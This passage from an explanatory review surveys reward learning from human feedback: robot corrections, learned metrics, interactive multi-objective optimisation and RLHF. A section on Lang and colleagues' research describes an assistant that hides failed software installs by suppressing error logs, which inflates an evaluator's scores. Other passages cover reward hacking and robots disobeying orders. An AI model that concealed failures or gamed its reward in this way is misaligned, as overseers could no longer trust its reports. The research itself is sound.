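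Li and colleagues' program instead uses all the pushes so far. For each possible set of weights, it adds up how good the path was after each push, giving recent ones more importance, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total achievable with the same number of pushes. Weights under which the person's sequence is nearly optimal become more likely. In their user studies, this worked better than treating each push separately or using only the final path. But the reward is still a weighted list of known features, so a longer sequence won't help a robot that has no feature for wet surfaces.

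### Following the order or the preference behind it

A robot that disregards a correction because it can't explain it is disobeying in a small way. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is justified, comparing a robot that does exactly what it is told with one that infers what the person wants from all their orders so far and acts on that.

Their central result is that if a person's orders sometimes don't match their preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than an obedient one. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so a robot with an accurate model of the person will disobey only when it expects the person to be better off as a result.

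Suppose someone tells a robot every morning whether to put their coffee on the left or the right of the desk. They always prefer the left, but one time in five they say "right" by mistake. A robot that obeys each order puts the coffee where they want it 80 per cent of the time. A robot that has heard five orders and follows the majority does so 94 per cent of the time, and it improves as it hears more.

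Now suppose that the person never misspeaks. They want the coffee on the right on the one day in five when their laptop is on the left, but the robot has no feature for laptops. It receives the same mixture of orders as before, treats the minority as slips of the tongue, and eventually puts the coffee on the left every day. It is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas an obedient robot would always be right. Each of its errors puts the coffee where it could spill on the laptop.

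The case for disobedience depends on the robot's model including what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues analyse how performance suffers when the model has the wrong features or a wrong assumption about how rational the person is, and how a robot might detect these errors. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

That also seems right to me as a default for corrections, if "obey" means making the requested change without drawing conclusions from it. The robot in the coffee example can put the cup where the person says without having learned anything about laptops. But the person will have to keep giving the order until they teach the robot what it is missing.

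### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a robot ask a person for data about the missing feature alone. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach a robot not to carry coffee over a laptop, they might start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away. Demonstrations of the whole task could also teach the feature, but they mix it with everything else the person wants.

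A neural network learns the new feature φ from a few of these movements, called feature traces. For an earlier position s and a later position s′ on the same trace, it models the probability that the feature is stronger at s as

e^φ(s) ÷ (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

Training makes this probability high, so φ falls steadily along each trace. It also makes φ about the same at the start of every trace, and about the same at the end of every trace, so all the traces share a common scale. The robot then adds φ to its list of features and learns a weight for it in the usual way. In experiments with a real arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less human data than learning from demonstrations without named features, and the resulting reward generalised better.

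*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot that asks for traces when it detects that its features can't explain a correction, then resumes learning. People can also teach several features one at a time before the robot starts work. Participants taught good features and found the procedure intuitive.

This removes the need for a complete list, but it is harder for the person than ranking. They have to know what is bothering them and be able to vary it without varying much else. A manager who could only say that a plan felt wrong could still rank it last, but wouldn't know where to begin a trace. The robot's inputs must also contain the relevant information. A robot can't learn about wet surfaces from traces if its inputs are the same for a wet table and a dry one.

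*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) makes it easier to isolate the feature by letting the person move objects instead of moving the robot. If the robot's path stays the same and someone slides the laptop out from under it, only the laptop can explain the correction. This would have helped with the paths that avoided both the person and the laptop. It is less obvious how to use this method for a criterion such as smooth motion, which doesn't depend on where objects are.

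### Having a language model write the list

Methods for robots can start from features such as distance, but a developer who wants to improve an AI travel planner may have only a few dozen thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, without explanations. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose what those users might have cared about.

The method works as follows:

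1. From a description of the task and the human feedback, the language model writes 17 candidate metrics. Most are criteria or detailed rubrics for a language model to apply as a judge.
2. The program can add candidates from a collection of 48 existing metrics. It then searches the descriptions of all the candidates and keeps the 30 most relevant.
3. It scores the outputs on these metrics and puts every metric on the same scale. With the scores in a matrix X and the human judgements in a list y, it finds the weights w, of total length 1, that maximise cov(Xw, y)². It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the weights again.
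4. It removes any generated metric with a negative weight and reports the others, along with their weights and how well they match the human judgements.

When every metric is on the same scale, the weight in step 3 is proportional to the metric's correlation with the human judgements. The program therefore ranks its candidates in the same order as Shavarani and colleagues' F-test would, but it also provides a way to produce the list of candidates. The developer can also read the result and may recognise a criterion nobody had written down, or notice one that makes no sense.

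About 80 human judgements were enough for AutoMetrics, and more hardly helped. Reward models typically need thousands. Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metric puts every pair of outputs in the same order as people do and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table compares AutoMetrics with asking a language model to judge the outputs.

| Task | Language-model judge (Qwen-3-32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen-3-32B) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
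|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Code completion | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Travel planning | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

With Qwen, AutoMetrics had the highest average on every task, although some margins were small. The correlations were still weak. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.38 means a metric agrees with people on 69 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0.15 means 57 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini, the metrics for travel planning were no better than chance. That task had only 37 training examples, and with so many candidate metrics, some will match a small sample by luck.

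Ryan and colleagues also used the metrics as an objective. They ran an airline-booking assistant eight times on each of 25 tasks, scored the 200 attempts with the benchmark's measure of success, and gave AutoMetrics those scores in place of human judgements. AutoMetrics proposed five metrics, and the filter removed two. An optimiser then used the other three to improve the assistant over 2,000 runs. On 25 new tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60 to 72 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when the optimiser used the benchmark's measure. The margins of error overlap, so the two results are about equal.

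This is encouraging evidence that a learned metric can remain useful under at least some optimisation. It is weaker evidence about omitted human criteria, because the target was a score that the benchmark could already calculate. Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics learned from so few tasks may reflect quirks of the data, and they want experts to look for spurious metrics that the filter misses.

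### Helping without learning the objective

All these methods try to describe what the person wants. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that works without such a description. The helper observes only what the other party does, never the quantity that party is trying to minimise, and still moves towards the best joint outcome. In the main example, the wearer of an exoskeleton adjusts their walking to save effort, and the machine can measure the walking but not the effort.

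An earlier paper, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, has the simplest version. The person chooses a number h, the machine chooses a number m, and the cost is ½h² + ½m². The best outcome is for both to be zero, but only the person knows this. Suppose the machine's current guess is that h should be 0 and m should be 0.8. Each round has two trials:

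- The machine holds m at 0.8. The person settles on the h that suits them best, which is 0, and the machine records it as its new guess for h.
- The machine follows the rule m = h + 0.8, so that it moves whenever the person does. The person can now reduce the cost by moving to −0.4, which brings m down to 0.4. The machine takes 0.4 as its new guess for m.

The guess falls to 0.2 in the next round, then to 0.1, and so on. The machine never works out the cost function. It adjusts its movements in response to the person's and keeps whatever position the person moves it to.

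In the experiments, people recruited online moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's radius showed the current cost. Eighty played the version with one number each, from eight starting guesses, and another 60 played versions with up to two numbers each. The machine's guesses consistently approached the right answer within ten rounds.

The 2026 paper proves convergence for a much wider range of costs. According to Isa's poster for the paper (2026), the helper repeatedly picks a direction, commits to a rule linking its action to the other party's, and waits for the other party to adapt. If f* is the lowest possible cost, the expected gap after k rounds is at most

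ρᵏ × (starting gap) + ε,

where ρ is below 1 and ε comes from noise in the other party's behaviour. The cost must be smooth, and it must satisfy a condition that, roughly, rules out flat places where the process could stall short of the minimum. The helper must also be able to find directions in which the other party's response is useful. A stronger response speeds up progress but amplifies the noise.

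This is attractive for omitted criteria because nobody has to list them. If a strap chafes, the wearer will move differently, and the helper will adjust without representing chafing. But the wearer has to feel the problem and respond to it during the trial, and slow damage to a knee might not affect how they walk today. The experiments avoided this difficulty because the circle displayed the entire cost at every moment, and Isa and colleagues (2025) call the prescribed cost a key limitation. The helper also finds a good setting for one situation without any account of why it is good, so it may have to start again on a different slope, and nobody can check its reasoning for errors.

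### Whether a learned criterion becomes another proxy

Once an optimiser starts to improve a learned criterion, that criterion becomes part of the measured objective and carries the usual risks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about harm applies to any incomplete set of attributes, so adding one more avoids the problem only if nothing else was missing. Their model also assumes that the score tracks each chosen attribute perfectly, which a criterion inferred from five rankings or 80 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings won't do.

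The optimiser could learn the wrong criterion from the delivery manager's rankings. Suppose the manager really minds danger, and the hilliest routes among the first five plans were also the most dangerous. The optimiser, now minimising climb, finds a route with only 40 metres of climbing, along a ring road full of lorries. This plan is the best so far on the learned criterion, but the manager ranks it last. Adding it to the other five reduces the correlation between climb and the ranking from 0.99 to 0.08.

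The first five rankings couldn't be used to tell danger from climb, because the two went together in every plan shown. This is the same problem as the robot that mistook avoiding a person for avoiding a laptop, except that here optimising climb produced the case that separated the two criteria. It's therefore worth asking for new rankings after the optimiser has acted on a learned criterion, with the solutions that do best on it included.

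Shavarani and colleagues' loop does this to some extent, because it collects a new ranking after every 30 rounds of search and can switch an objective back off. A developer who fits a metric once and optimises it for months has no such check. Re-ranking can still fail if the manager doesn't know about the lorries, or if a person ranks strategically. Even when the new ranking shows that climb is a poor substitute for danger, it doesn't add danger to the list.

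## What the human can and cannot see of the trade-offs

The delivery manager rejected the ring-road plan because they knew about the lorries. In a table of delivery times, costs and metres climbed, the same plan could have looked like an excellent choice.

Three things can prevent a decision maker from making a useful correction. They see only a few of the possible solutions, so there may be a better one that the program never showed them. They often see scores instead of consequences, such as a figure of 40 metres without the route it describes. And they may not see the omitted criterion at all. A map would show the manager the ring road, but it wouldn't show the lorries unless somebody had counted the traffic. Adding rows to the table makes it more likely to include a good plan, but it doesn't give the manager any information about the lorries.

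### How little of the front a person inspects

With m objectives, the Pareto front usually has m − 1 dimensions, because fixing all but one of the objectives determines the best value of the last. If each dimension is divided into ten levels, covering the front takes 10² = 100 points with three objectives and 10⁵ = 100,000 with six. A person who inspects 20 solutions therefore sees 20 per cent of the points with three objectives and 0.02 per cent with six.

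This overstates the problem a little, because nobody needs to look at plans that are far over budget. If the person can narrow each of the five dimensions from ten levels to three, only 243 points remain, and 20 solutions cover 8 per cent of them. But the person then rules out the other 99,757 points without knowing what they contain.

### Narrowing the search with bounds

Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, describe a program that narrows the search in this way and then checks whether it has cut off anything good. Some of the same researchers built ALMo, the radiotherapy planner, and the new program, Active-MoSH, uses the same aims and strict limits, here called soft and hard bounds. Each round works as follows:

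1. The program shows a few solutions.
2. The person moves one bound on one objective, or leaves them all alone.
3. The program updates its estimates of the person's bounds and of the weights they put on each objective.
4. It searches again and, like ALMo, picks a small set of solutions to suit a wide range of possible weights.

The program assumes that each bound a person enters is the fixed true bound they have in mind plus some random error. It may therefore search with a slightly looser limit than the one a clinician typed, even though the limit is called hard.

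To learn the weights, the program converts the moved bound into a ranking of the solutions on the screen, with those nearest the new bound at the top. It then asks how likely that ranking is under different weights. If some set of weights gives three solutions utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e² ÷ (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.49.

This is the chance of choosing the best of the three, multiplied by the chance of choosing the better of the remaining two. The reverse order has a probability of only 0.02, so seeing it would be strong evidence against those weights. The conversion may misrepresent what the clinician wants. A clinician who lowers the bladder limit to 550 centigrays may want plans well below 550, but the program ranks the plans closest to 550 first.

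The check for overlooked solutions is a sensitivity analysis called C-MoSH. It loosens one hard bound by a small amount ε and looks for a solution x that improves some other objective f on its value in the best solution so far, x*. The improvement is

I(x) = max{f(x) − f(x*), 0},

and the program looks for the x with the highest expected improvement that respects all the other bounds. Suppose the best plan so far covers 95 per cent of the tumour and the bladder limit is 601. If a limit of 610 would allow 98 per cent coverage, the program shows that plan to the clinician, who can decide whether the limit was worth keeping. If loosening the bounds gains nothing, the clinician has some reason to think that no better plan lies just outside them. The analysis says little about plans much further away.

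### What the tests of Active-MoSH found

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with a known best solution and measured how close the best solution displayed came to it. After they adjusted for how long each kind of feedback takes, Active-MoSH reached 97 per cent of the best possible utility on a radiotherapy case, or 99 per cent with the sensitivity analysis, while rankings and pairwise choices reached 77 to 80 per cent. On a structural engineering problem, rankings and pairwise choices reached 92 to 97 per cent, so there was much less to gain. The simulations can't show that the sensitivity analysis makes people more confident, because the researchers assumed this when they made the simulated person move the bounds further after the analysis found an improvement.

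A study with 21 online workers tested this. They chose AI-generated magazine covers of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama, balancing realism against vivid colour to suit a brief. Each person used Active-MoSH and three simpler kinds of feedback. The analysis covered only second sessions, to reduce the effect of novelty.

| Kind of feedback | Trust (out of 5) | Mental effort (out of 5) | Seconds per response |
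|---|---|---|---|
| Active-MoSH with sensitivity analysis | 4.50 | 3.75 | 9.7 |
| Choosing between pairs | 3.83 | 2.75 | 2.8 |
| Ranking the top three | 4.00 | 3.00 | 16.7 |
| Ranking everything | 3.50 | 2.25 | 11.5 |

By the second round, Active-MoSH had shown people better images than methods based on pairwise choices or full rankings, though both results were borderline (p = 0.05). Its advantage over ranking the top three was not significant.

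Chen and colleagues also used when people stopped as a sign of confidence. They divided the round in which the first good image appeared by the total number of rounds, so someone who sees a good image in round four and stops after round five scores 0.8. The average was 0.80 with the sensitivity analysis and 0.62 without it. This is decent evidence that the analysis helps people stop, but they acknowledge that tired participants may stop early too. Oddly, when sessions are the same length, the measure also gives a higher score to a method that takes longer to show a good image. In a five-round session, a method that shows one in round one scores 0.2, while one that takes until round four scores 0.8.

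In a more realistic test, one expert planned radiotherapy for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes for each case. On a scale where the clinic's approved plans would score 1, the expert averaged 1.11 with Active-MoSH and about 0.8 with each of the other methods. For one patient, the expert found a plan with slightly more tumour coverage than the approved one (96.0 against 95.6 per cent) and a lower bladder dose (436 against 458 centigrays). These results are promising at most, because the test involved only one expert and three cases.

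None of these tests covers a trade-off against something unmeasured, and the sensitivity analysis couldn't reveal one, because each f in its calculation is an objective on the list. A clinician can use it to see how much coverage a higher bladder dose would add, but not whether the same change would make the treatment more painful, unless someone has added a measure of pain. The magazine study might have shown whether people notice such effects, because participants saw the images as well as the scores. But they were instructed to disregard everything except realism and colour, so anyone who noticed that Einstein had three hands was supposed to ignore it.

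The higher trust ratings may therefore have a drawback. A person who believes the program has checked for overlooked alternatives may be less inclined to look for problems it could not check for.

### Preferences that change during the search

Active-MoSH assumes that the person has an ideal set of bounds from the start and only reports them imprecisely. Korhonen and Wallenius (1997), in *Behavioral Issues in MCDM*, questioned such assumptions in multiple-criteria decision making, the field that interactive methods come from. According to Ceyhan's summary, they found that people learn their preferences gradually, make mistakes, and can end with different solutions depending on where they start and which path they take. *Behavioral Issues in MCDM* draws on the two researchers' personal observations, so it is better evidence that these things happen than of how often they happen.

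A surprising answer may be neither a mistake nor a sign of an omitted criterion, because the person may have learned something and changed their mind. Suppose a clinician keeps the bladder limit at 601 for three rounds, then sees how low the dose can go and lowers the limit to 520. A program that gives all four statements equal weight will treat the change of mind as noise and estimate the limit at about 581. Giving recent answers more weight, as Li and colleagues did with pushes on a robot arm, would help, but it would also make the program more sensitive to a careless last answer.

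Path dependence can arise even if the person learns nothing. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) discusses two well-known biases that could produce it. People judge an outcome against a reference point, which can shift with the options they have already rejected, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Suppose a delivery manager values a minute at €1,200 but counts every loss double. If they start from the 36-minute plan at €9,000 and the program offers the 38-minute plan at €6,000, they refuse, because they would save €3,000 but lose two minutes, which feels like losing €4,800. If they start from the 38-minute plan and the program offers the faster one, they refuse again, because they would gain two minutes worth €2,400 but pay €3,000 more, which feels like losing €6,000. They keep whichever plan they saw first, although without the bias they would prefer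 the 38-minute plan both times.

NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately poor point and improves every objective at each step, so the person never has to accept a loss to continue. A simpler precaution is to run the search twice from different starting points and compare the results.

In a later textbook, Korhonen and Wallenius discuss "premature stopping" and distinguish behavioural from mathematical convergence. Roughly, a search has converged behaviourally when the person no longer wants to change anything, and mathematically when no better solution remains. The manager's search in the example has converged behaviourally but not mathematically.

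### Answers that people use to steer

Even someone with settled preferences may not report them faithfully. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see in full. In each round, the algorithm picked a position using Bayesian optimisation, as LILO does, and the participant gave a height for the curve there.

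An honest participant would read off the height. But if the algorithm is about to concentrate on a small hill it has found, while the real peak lies unexplored to the left, a participant can draw the search towards the peak by exaggerating the next answer on that side.

Participants often distorted their answers, by an average of about 20 on a scale from 0 (truthful) to 100 (the largest distortion the screen allowed). They reached higher points than the same algorithm did with truthful answers, and in fewer rounds. Only two of the 21 did worse than the algorithm. One had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen. Moderate distortion seemed to work best.

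The participants knew where the peak was and had the same objective as the algorithm. A real decision maker rarely knows the best solution in advance, so their steering could easily misdirect the search. The study also showed participants the algorithm's current estimates. In a small pilot without that display, participants were much worse at steering.

Strategic answers cause more trouble when a program learns a criterion from them. Colella and colleagues give the example of someone who clicks "like" on a *Hobbit* film they didn't enjoy because they want more recommendations of Tolkien-style fantasy. This may improve the next recommendations, but the system has recorded a taste the person doesn't have. A manager who ranks a mediocre flat route first to get more flat routes would cause a similar problem for Shavarani and colleagues' test for hidden objectives. The test would probably detect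 that climb matters to the manager, but it would also treat the plan's other unusual features as things the manager liked.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In the work described so far, people knew what they were judging. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell went further and assumed that the human sees the complete state at every check. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without that assumption. In RLHF, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, a reward model learns from their choices, and the system is then trained towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

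In one example, an AI assistant installs software on a computer. It first installs graphics card drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding an instruction to the command, and the evaluator would subtract another point for a failure hidden this way.

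If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Say they think the two are equally likely:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
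| Assistant stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying with errors visible is worth (11 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 on average. Trying with errors suppressed is worth (11 − 5) ÷ 2 = 3, but the evaluator estimates it at (11 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The reward model learns the evaluator's estimates, so training favours suppressing the errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if the evaluator overestimates its outcomes by more on average, counting underestimates as zero, and its average value looks higher to the evaluator. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

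The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy lowers E⁻ but also lowers J. The AI system gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but the improvement isn't worth the loss in J. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look the best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults compared with the truly best one. The argument is short. By definition,

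J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Making the evaluator more suspicious can discourage hidden failures, but it can also cause overjustification. In the example, training favours open installation once the evaluator thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a log showing only the drivers hides a failure. Now suppose CUDA works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. To an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that such a log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4 points, while trying openly appears to be worth its true value of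 −2.5. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the alternative looks dishonest.

The model greatly simplifies evaluators by assuming that they calculate an expected value over everything that might have happened and choose accordingly, apart from random error. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect real evaluators to do at least as badly as those in the model. As evidence that the problem occurs in practice, they cite two 2024 papers, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues, which they say found that deceptive behaviour emerged from training when evaluators saw only part of what happened or had little time.

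A better training method could account for what the evaluator was able to see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples, all of which ordinary RLHF got wrong. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. The feedback may still fit several sets of values. A successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the cases are equally likely, an average of 11 could mean that both are worth 11, or that success is worth 1 with errors visible and 21 with errors suppressed. An assistant trained on the second reading would suppress errors even though the training method had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

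### Showing people more and asking them less

A more varied sample lets people inspect more of the range of outcomes, but it doesn't help them tell apart outcomes that look identical. An evaluator who reads a thousand logs that mention only the drivers still won't know which of them omit a failure.

That calls for a view of what happened instead of a score or a summary. The manager could look at routes on a map, and the evaluator could read the commands the assistant ran. A fuller view takes longer to inspect, though, and people can misread it. Lang and colleagues mention an early RLHF experiment in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. People who use a dashboard to watch a language model search for better programs must also choose between a manageable summary and a record too long to read in full.

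One compromise is to inspect a few cases fully and the rest less thoroughly. Suppose the evaluator reads the full record for a share q of the assistant's hidden failures, and the reward model learns the average of their judgements. If CUDA works half the time, suppressing errors gets an average score of 4.5 − 1.5q. This falls below the 3.5 for open installation only when q is more than two-thirds, so occasional checks wouldn't be enough. If the evaluator scored every hidden failure they discovered at −20 instead of −5, checking slightly more than one in nine would be enough. But the penalty would then be far larger than the harm, and the assistant might become overcautious about anything that resembled hiding.

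Colella and colleagues' pilot suggests that explanations help people steer, and ParetoChat's account of how it translated a request at least lets the user spot a bad translation. An explanation is less reliable when people are also training the system that gives it. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they aren't. If people reward reassuring reports, training will favour them. It would be better to find out what the system has recorded about the outcome, but Lang and colleagues say that how to do this is an unsolved problem.

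Asking fewer questions leaves people more attention for this kind of inspection. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank (2022)* warns that supplying weights or target levels throughout a search is demanding and that people are likely to make errors. In the magazine study, people likewise found setting bounds harder than making pairwise choices, and could answer three pairs in the time it took to move one bound. But a bound can convey more information than three pairs, and participants rated Active-MoSH the most expressive method. It seems sensible to use easy comparisons early, while people are still learning what is possible, and save precise limits for later. The program should also ask again after the solutions change substantially, when old answers are least likely to apply.

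None of this helps if the decision maker has no way of learning about the omitted criterion. A manager at a desk may never find out about the lorries from a map, an explanation or a well-timed question. The couriers would notice the lorries on the first evening, so the manager could show the couriers the plan beforehand, or try it for one shift before letting the optimiser build on it.

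## Correcting the reward while a model is being trained

A manager who tries a delivery plan for one shift learns what the couriers think of that plan, but not what they will think of the one the optimiser produces next month. RLHF has the same problem, because training changes the behaviour that people are judging.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by running all the steps of RLHF at once. While the policy learns to play a game or control a simulated robot, a person compares one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour, and the program keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

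The program presents most of its questions early in training and the rest as the policy improves. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

They also tested asking all the questions at the beginning of training. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. An untrained policy mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about missing and little about scoring.

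### Why old judgements go stale

A reward model is usually too simple to match human judgement everywhere, so it is most accurate on the kind of behaviour people have judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that training can therefore miss the best policy, even with unlimited data, if all the data comes from the original model.

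Suppose the true value of a summary with n sentences is 10n − n², but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship with length. At first, the language model writes summaries of one to three sentences, worth 9, 16 and 21. The longer summary wins every comparison, so the reward model learns to reward length. Training then makes the summaries longer. Their true value peaks at 25 with five sentences and falls to 9 with nine, while the predicted reward keeps rising. More comparisons of the original summaries wouldn't help, because the reward model already ranks those summaries correctly.

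According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement, an effect called over-optimisation.

The usual defence against an incomplete reward is to subtract from it a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model. This keeps the policy close to behaviour that people have judged, but a strong penalty could also keep a summarisation model writing three sentences when five would be better.

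### Asking again or reusing old answers

The direct solution is to collect new judgements. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online RLHF as a loop in which each round samples two answers from the current policy, collects a judgement of which is better, adds it to the data and updates the policy. For one such method, it proves that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, so the bound on the average shortfall roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that a judgement is available in every round.

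A few rounds of collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model may provide most of the benefit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting the policy from the base model was the most robust approach, although it left less room to optimise. The preferences came from a gold reward model, so the plateau is weak evidence of when gains would level off with human raters, who might notice new kinds of fault in later rounds.

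Online feedback can also reduce the number of judgements needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Timing is only part of the reason, because their algorithm also estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to choose informative comparisons. By extrapolation, they expect one million labels to match offline RLHF trained on one billion.

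Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without asking anyone anything. Their method gives each old comparison a weight based on how likely the current policy would be to produce the two replies:

w = (current probability of reply 1 ÷ original probability of reply 1) × (the same ratio for reply 2).

The program periodically refits the reward model with these weights, then continues training. In the summary example, suppose the original data included a few comparisons between summaries of seven and eight sentences, worth 21 and 16 respectively. As the policy starts to write summaries of that length, those comparisons get more weight, and the reward model learns to score the shorter summaries higher.

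On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this did significantly better than standard RLHF. But if each of two replies has become 50 times as likely, their comparison gets a weight of 2,500, so one careless judgement can have an enormous effect. Methods of this kind often shrink large weights, which introduces some bias. Reweighting also can't be used to learn that eight sentences are too many if the original data contains no summary longer than three.

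Other methods let the reward model adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it using groups of replies from the current policy, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal activity. Adapting the reward model may stop a policy from exploiting a fixed pattern, but it seems unlikely to add a criterion missing from the original judgements, since neither source includes new human judgements.

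### Changing the weights

When developers write the reward by hand, they can change it directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), citing Booth and colleagues (2023), describes the usual approach as trial and error, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove unwanted incentives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this can eventually work but is slow and depends on expertise that many people who know the task lack.

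The simplest way to correct a reward is to change the weights of its terms. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, compared how a human expert and a language model, OpenAI's o3, did this for a simulated racing car. The reward was a weighted sum of terms that rewarded speed, penalised leaving the track, and encouraged the car to follow a set line or keep to one side of it. Both could change the weights but not the terms.

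The expert and the language model each chose a set of weights, and the researchers trained a car with them and tested it on 250 attempts at a lap. The researchers then gave both the same kind of text summary of the results so far, including the earlier weights, and asked for new ones. Neither the expert nor the model could watch the car.

| Round | Language model: laps completed | Language model: left the track | Expert: laps completed | Expert: left the track |
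|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 25.2% | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 32.0% | 66.0% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 26.4% | 86.8% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 18.4% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 22.0% |

The remaining attempts ran out of time, which happened to 94 per cent of the laps in the expert's first round. The expert made larger changes than the language model and reached a better result, then lost most of it in the last round. Keeping the best car instead of the last one would have avoided that loss. The language model improved sooner and varied less after its first correction. The comparison includes only one sequence of weights from each, so it can't show which would usually do better.

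Both were working towards a fast lap without leaving the track, which the summaries measured well. A car that finished quickly but swerved constantly might also have looked excellent in them. Someone watching a video could have spotted the swerving, but would still have needed a reward term for it.

### Adding or removing a term

Adding a term to the reward is harder when nobody can write a formula for it. Christiano and colleagues instead asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright. The robot did significantly better than when it was trained on comparisons generated from the task's own reward. That reward already included a simple bonus for staying upright, but the raters' judgements were more useful. The result comes from a single run with human feedback.

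Removing an unwanted term raises a different problem, because the model may already have adapted to it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting such a reward into a clean part and an exploited part, then training the model again. In this case, developers could:

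- Drop the reward for apologies. The method also penalises large changes from the existing model, so some of the habit may survive.
- Penalise apologies. This removes the habit faster but also discourages apologies that a user deserves.
- Set a limit. The penalty rises when the average score on the exploited part exceeds a ceiling and falls when it drops below.
- Generate several replies and keep those that score well without relying on apologies.

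Setting a limit seems most sensible for apologies, which are sometimes appropriate. A penalty makes more sense for behaviour that is never acceptable. All four options require someone to correctly identify which part of the reward the model is exploiting.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

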